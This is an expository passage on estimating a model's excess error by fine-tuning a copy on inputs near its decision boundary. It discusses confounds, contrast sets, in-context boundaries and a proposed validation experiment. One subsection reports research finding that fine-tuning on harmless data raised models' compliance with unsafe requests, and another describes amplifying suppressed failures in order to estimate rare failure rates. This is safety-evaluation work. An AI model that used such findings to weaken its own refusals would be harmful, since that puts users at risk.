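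### What can distort the measurement

#### Near-duplicates and shortcuts

If the band contains several versions of the same question, a random split will put some in the tuning half and others in the test half. The copy can then get test questions right by memorizing their near-duplicates. Suppose 50 of the 500 invented test inputs have near-duplicates in the tuning half, and that the original got 30 of them wrong while the copy gets them all right. On the other 450 inputs, errors fall from 120 to 90. The error rate therefore drops by 12 points across all 500 inputs, but by only 6.7 points on the 450 without near-duplicates. The tester can avoid this problem by grouping similar inputs before the split and putting each group entirely in one half.

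Even when training and test tasks are carefully separated, a model can score well by using a shortcut that works on both. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) fine-tuned language models to find the step at which an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. In the data, a simple rule based on a cue in the text found the right step in all but one case. The tuned models scored 99.7–100% on tasks held out from training, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added text that interfered with the cue. Before fine-tuning, the same text had lowered the score of one of these models by only 4.5 points.

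Liu, Schwartz and Smith found a similar problem in a challenge set meant to test numerical reasoning. ESIM closed the whole gap after fine-tuning on 100 examples, which is too few to learn arithmetic. Three simple rules scored above 80% on this set. For instance, 35% of the examples contained "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of those had the same label.

If the copy learns a shortcut, the lower bound still holds for inputs that contain the cue, because the copy's answers are more accurate there. But the bound may be measuring the original's failure to use an accidental pattern in the data, and correcting that failure would not help users whose inputs lack the cue.

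#### Sampling noise

The lower bound applies to the true drop, but a tester only measures the drop on a sample. With the 85 corrections and 25 new errors in the invented example, the standard error of the 12-point drop is about 2 points. At 95% confidence, the original model's excess error is at least 8.7 points. With only 100 test inputs in the same proportions, this minimum would be 4.5 points. Testing both models on the same inputs helps reduce the sampling error, because inputs that both get right or both get wrong add nothing to the measured drop.

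#### Effects outside the band

Training on a few examples can change a model's answers to very different inputs. For example, suppose a linear model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and training has to raise the output at (1, 1) by 1. The smallest weight change that does this adds 0.5 to each weight. This raises the output at the distant point (10, 10) by 10 but doesn't change the output at the closer point (1, −1).

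Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove a general version of this result for models trained on squared error. They define spillover as the average squared change in a model's output on some other set of inputs. Under their conditions, and leaving out constants, it is at least

γ² × (average squared change on the training examples),

where γ measures how strongly the weight changes available to training also affect the other inputs. If γ is well above zero, training cannot fit the new examples without changing outputs elsewhere.

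In experiments on artificial data, spillover followed this overlap rather than the distance between inputs. Penalising weight changes made them smaller but did not prevent spillover. However, the models were small, and the theorem concerns training on a few examples. Awasthi and colleagues note that its implications weaken as the number of examples grows, so it may guarantee very little for a copy trained on 500 examples.

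The lower bound still holds despite spillover, because both error rates are measured inside the band. But the copy may do worse outside the band, so a tester should also compare the two models on a random sample from there before replacing the original. For instance, if the copy improved by 12 points on the 10% of inputs inside the band but lost 2 points on the other 90%, it would be worse overall.

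#### Data format

The form of the training examples also matters. A copy that learns to answer "1" or "0" receives the same information as one that learns to write "positive" or "negative", but the two may respond differently to reworded questions. A small drop in error may therefore mean that the format was unsuitable. The tester can try several formats and keep the best copy, again using inputs outside the test half to choose it. The original model and the copy should each receive the test questions in a format that suits them. Otherwise, part of the drop may come from the copy learning the expected form of answer.

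#### Changed safety behaviour

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on harmless data made models more likely to help with harmful requests. The study fine-tuned two open models on two general instruction datasets without safety-related questions, then gave each model 440 unsafe requests. The share of requests the models fulfilled rose substantially in every case.

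The size of the increase depended partly on chance. With the same data and settings, one small Llama model fulfilled 73% or 82% of the requests after four passes through the data, depending on the random seed. Results also varied between repeated tests of a single model when it sampled its answers.

These results count directly against studying a model's refusals through a fine-tuned copy. If a tester fine-tunes a copy on borderline requests and it then helps with dangerous ones, the original model might still have refused all the dangerous requests.

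Fraser and colleagues also trained a model on its own answers to the same questions. This raised harmfulness far less than training on human-written answers did, so the main cause seems to be the new content rather than the fine-tuning process. As a control, a tester could likewise train another copy of the model on the original's own answers to the tuning half. That copy receives no new labels, so any improvement comes from the training procedure.

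### When an altered model can reveal the original's failure rate

Failures of an altered model can provide evidence about the original if the tester knows exactly how the two are related. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use this to measure failures too rare to count directly. They take a base model M and a version N that developers have fine-tuned to fail less often. At each step they compute new probabilities for the next token u:

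log p(u) = log p_M(u) + α[log p_M(u) − log p_N(u)] − log Z,

where log Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the base model. Higher values push the output further from the fine-tuned model and make the suppressed failure more common.

In the main example, developers had trained Qwen3-8B to write code that compares two secret tokens without revealing anything about them through its running time. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test. Two thousand samples typically contain no failures, but at α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 samples failed.

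The token probabilities of those 124 failures show how fast the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α. Assuming this slope stays roughly constant, the method extrapolates the failure rate back to the original model. For example, if the slope were 1.5, a 12% failure rate at α = 4.5 would imply a rate of 0.12 × e^(−1.5 × 5.5) at α = −1, or about 3 in 100,000. A second estimate weights each sampled failure by how much less likely the original model was to produce it than the model it was sampled from.

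Across 41 tests, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. Weighting was more accurate for short expressions, where failures took a single form. Its estimates were sometimes far off for longer code, because the altered model did not reproduce every kind of failure.

This is a qualified exception to the rule that a tuned copy does not reveal the original's behaviour, because the tester has to correct for the difference between the models using the token probabilities of both. Without that correction, a failure rate of 12% from the altered model would be wrong by a factor of thousands as an estimate of the original's rate. A tester could try the same correction on text from a boundary-tuned copy, but Reichherzer and colleagues did not test this. It would be of little use for an ordinary classifier, because the tester can run the original on each input.

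### Measuring near the boundary without training

Contrast sets test the original model directly. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), experts take examples from a test set and make small changes that usually alter the correct answer. One example pairs two photographs with a true statement about two dogs, and changing "two" to "three" makes the statement false.

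A model is consistent on a contrast set only if it gets every example in the set right. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each of four examples correctly would be consistent on only 66% of such sets. Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten language datasets, and models scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original tests. For many of the datasets, about one person-week of work produced roughly 1,000 examples.

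The experts work near the true boundary without consulting a model, whereas fine-tuning starts from inputs near the model's estimated boundary. A contrast set can therefore expose confident errors that the band excludes. In the made-up classifier, an expert might change an input from 8.4 to 8.6, where the missing subgroup begins. This would change the correct answer without changing the classifier's answer.

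Contrast sets also reduce the problem of noisy labels, since the experts choose changes that clearly affect the answer. Most of the errors these sets reveal are probably excess error. However, the examples are not a random sample of ordinary use, so the model's error rate on them is not its failure rate in ordinary use. Gardner and colleagues stress that a good score does not prove that a model follows the correct boundary, because nobody can write every possible variation.

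A tester can ask a language model to produce the edits itself. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 medical exam questions and asked for the smallest realistic change that would make a chosen alternative answer correct. One question was about the dose of a blood thinner for a patient weighing 50 kg. Changing the weight to 100 kg raised the correct dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units, one of the other options.

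Only 228 of the 900 attempts succeeded. The best model answered 87.1% of the original questions correctly but produced a valid edit for 63.3%. This suggests that a model can answer a question correctly without being able to identify which facts the answer depends on. But language models judged whether the edits were plausible, and no clinician checked them. Writing a good edit is a different skill from answering the edited question, so a failed attempt does not establish that the model would misclassify nearby cases.

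Developers can also train a model on edited examples. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) fine-tuned a model that checks statements against tables, using 100 to 300 altered examples at a time, including counterfactual ones. The researchers expected the model to handle both original and altered data after training, but they report that the change in inputs hurt its performance. They suspect that the model relied on accidental patterns in one dataset that did not hold in the other. A tester who got this result could not tell whether the original model's errors were hard to remove or the edited examples were a poor training set.

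### Mapping boundaries from examples in a prompt

Through in-context learning, language models can also learn a classification task from labelled examples in their prompt, without any change to their weights. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) mapped the resulting decision boundaries in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. Each input was a pair of numbers with one of two labels. They put up to 256 labelled examples in the prompt, asked the model to classify every point on a 50 × 50 grid, and coloured each point by the model's answer.

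The maps were fragmented for every model tested, from a Llama model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-4o. Even when a straight line separated the classes, patches of one answer appeared inside the area of the other. Adding more examples improved accuracy but did not make the boundaries smooth. Renaming the labels or reordering the examples also changed the maps. Storing the model's weights at lower precision changed answers mainly where the model had been close to 50–50.

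These findings complicate the first step of the measurement. If the boundary is fragmented, a band around it may cover a large part of the input space. Reordering the prompt may also move the boundary, so the tester has to fix the exact prompt and numerical precision before choosing the band. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and pairs of numbers are an unusual input for a language model, so boundaries may be smoother for newer models and more natural tasks.

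Zhao and colleagues then added examples near the estimated boundary to the prompt. In each round, they took the grid points with the highest entropy, then labelled and added some that were far apart. With 32 to 256 examples, this produced smoother boundaries and higher test accuracy than adding random points. Fine-tuning a model on the examples from a single prompt did not make its boundary smooth, but fine-tuning on 1,000 other classification tasks did.

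The experiment supports the claim that labels near the boundary improve the estimate of where the true boundary lies. It also suggests a version of the measurement that takes less compute, in which the tester puts the tuning half into the prompt instead of training on it. The lower-bound argument also applies here, because the prompted model's error cannot fall below the lowest possible error. The weights stay the same, so removing the examples restores the original model exactly. But the prompted model is a different classifier, and its remaining mistakes may not be ones the original makes.

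### A direct test

No published experiment appears to have selected a band of inputs by a model's uncertainty, fine-tuned a copy of the model on part of that band, and used the drop in error on the rest to measure the original model's failures. The closest case is *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026), which describes a text classifier that answers "yes", "no" or "to be decided". Chandrasekaran trained the classifier for one extra round on 323 difficult examples, such as negations and hedged statements, and compared the versions before and after on 44,597 test inputs.

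Macro F1, the main accuracy measure, barely changed, from 0.8254 to 0.8252, while the rate of high-confidence errors fell from 5.58% to 4.85%. The examples may have taught the classifier to be less confident in cases where it should be, or the extra training may only have made it less confident in general. The comparison does not include a copy trained on 323 random examples, which would help to distinguish these explanations. The examples also came from the classifier's past mistakes, not from inputs on which it was unsure. Because the test covered all inputs instead of a band, it could have missed a large improvement on a few kinds of hard case.

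A proper test needs data for which the experimenter knows the lowest possible error. One way to get this is to take a dataset with clear answers and randomly flip a known share of the labels, say 10%. The experimenter could then remove two subgroups from the training data, one that falls near the model's decision boundary and one that falls far from it. After confirming that the model fails on both, the experimenter would:

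1. Choose a band using the original model's margin, group near-duplicates, and divide the groups into parts for tuning, for selecting a copy and for testing.
2. Train at least ten copies with different seeds on each of three sets: examples from the band, the same number of random examples, and the band examples with the original's own answers as labels.
3. Calculate a 95% lower bound on the original's excess error in the band and compare it with the known value.
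4. Measure how each copy's answers changed outside the band, including on the second missing subgroup and, for a language model, on a set of unsafe requests.
5. Repeat everything with new samples and new random flips.

The method would pass if the calculated bound were at or below the true excess error in about 95% of repetitions and close enough to it to be useful. A bound of 2 points would be valid but uninformative if the true excess were 20. The experimenter should also compare the labels and computation the method needs with those needed by two simpler methods, running a stronger model on the same test inputs and having two people label them independently. If either gave an equally tight bound with fewer labels or less computation, testers would have little reason to fine-tune a copy just to measure failures.
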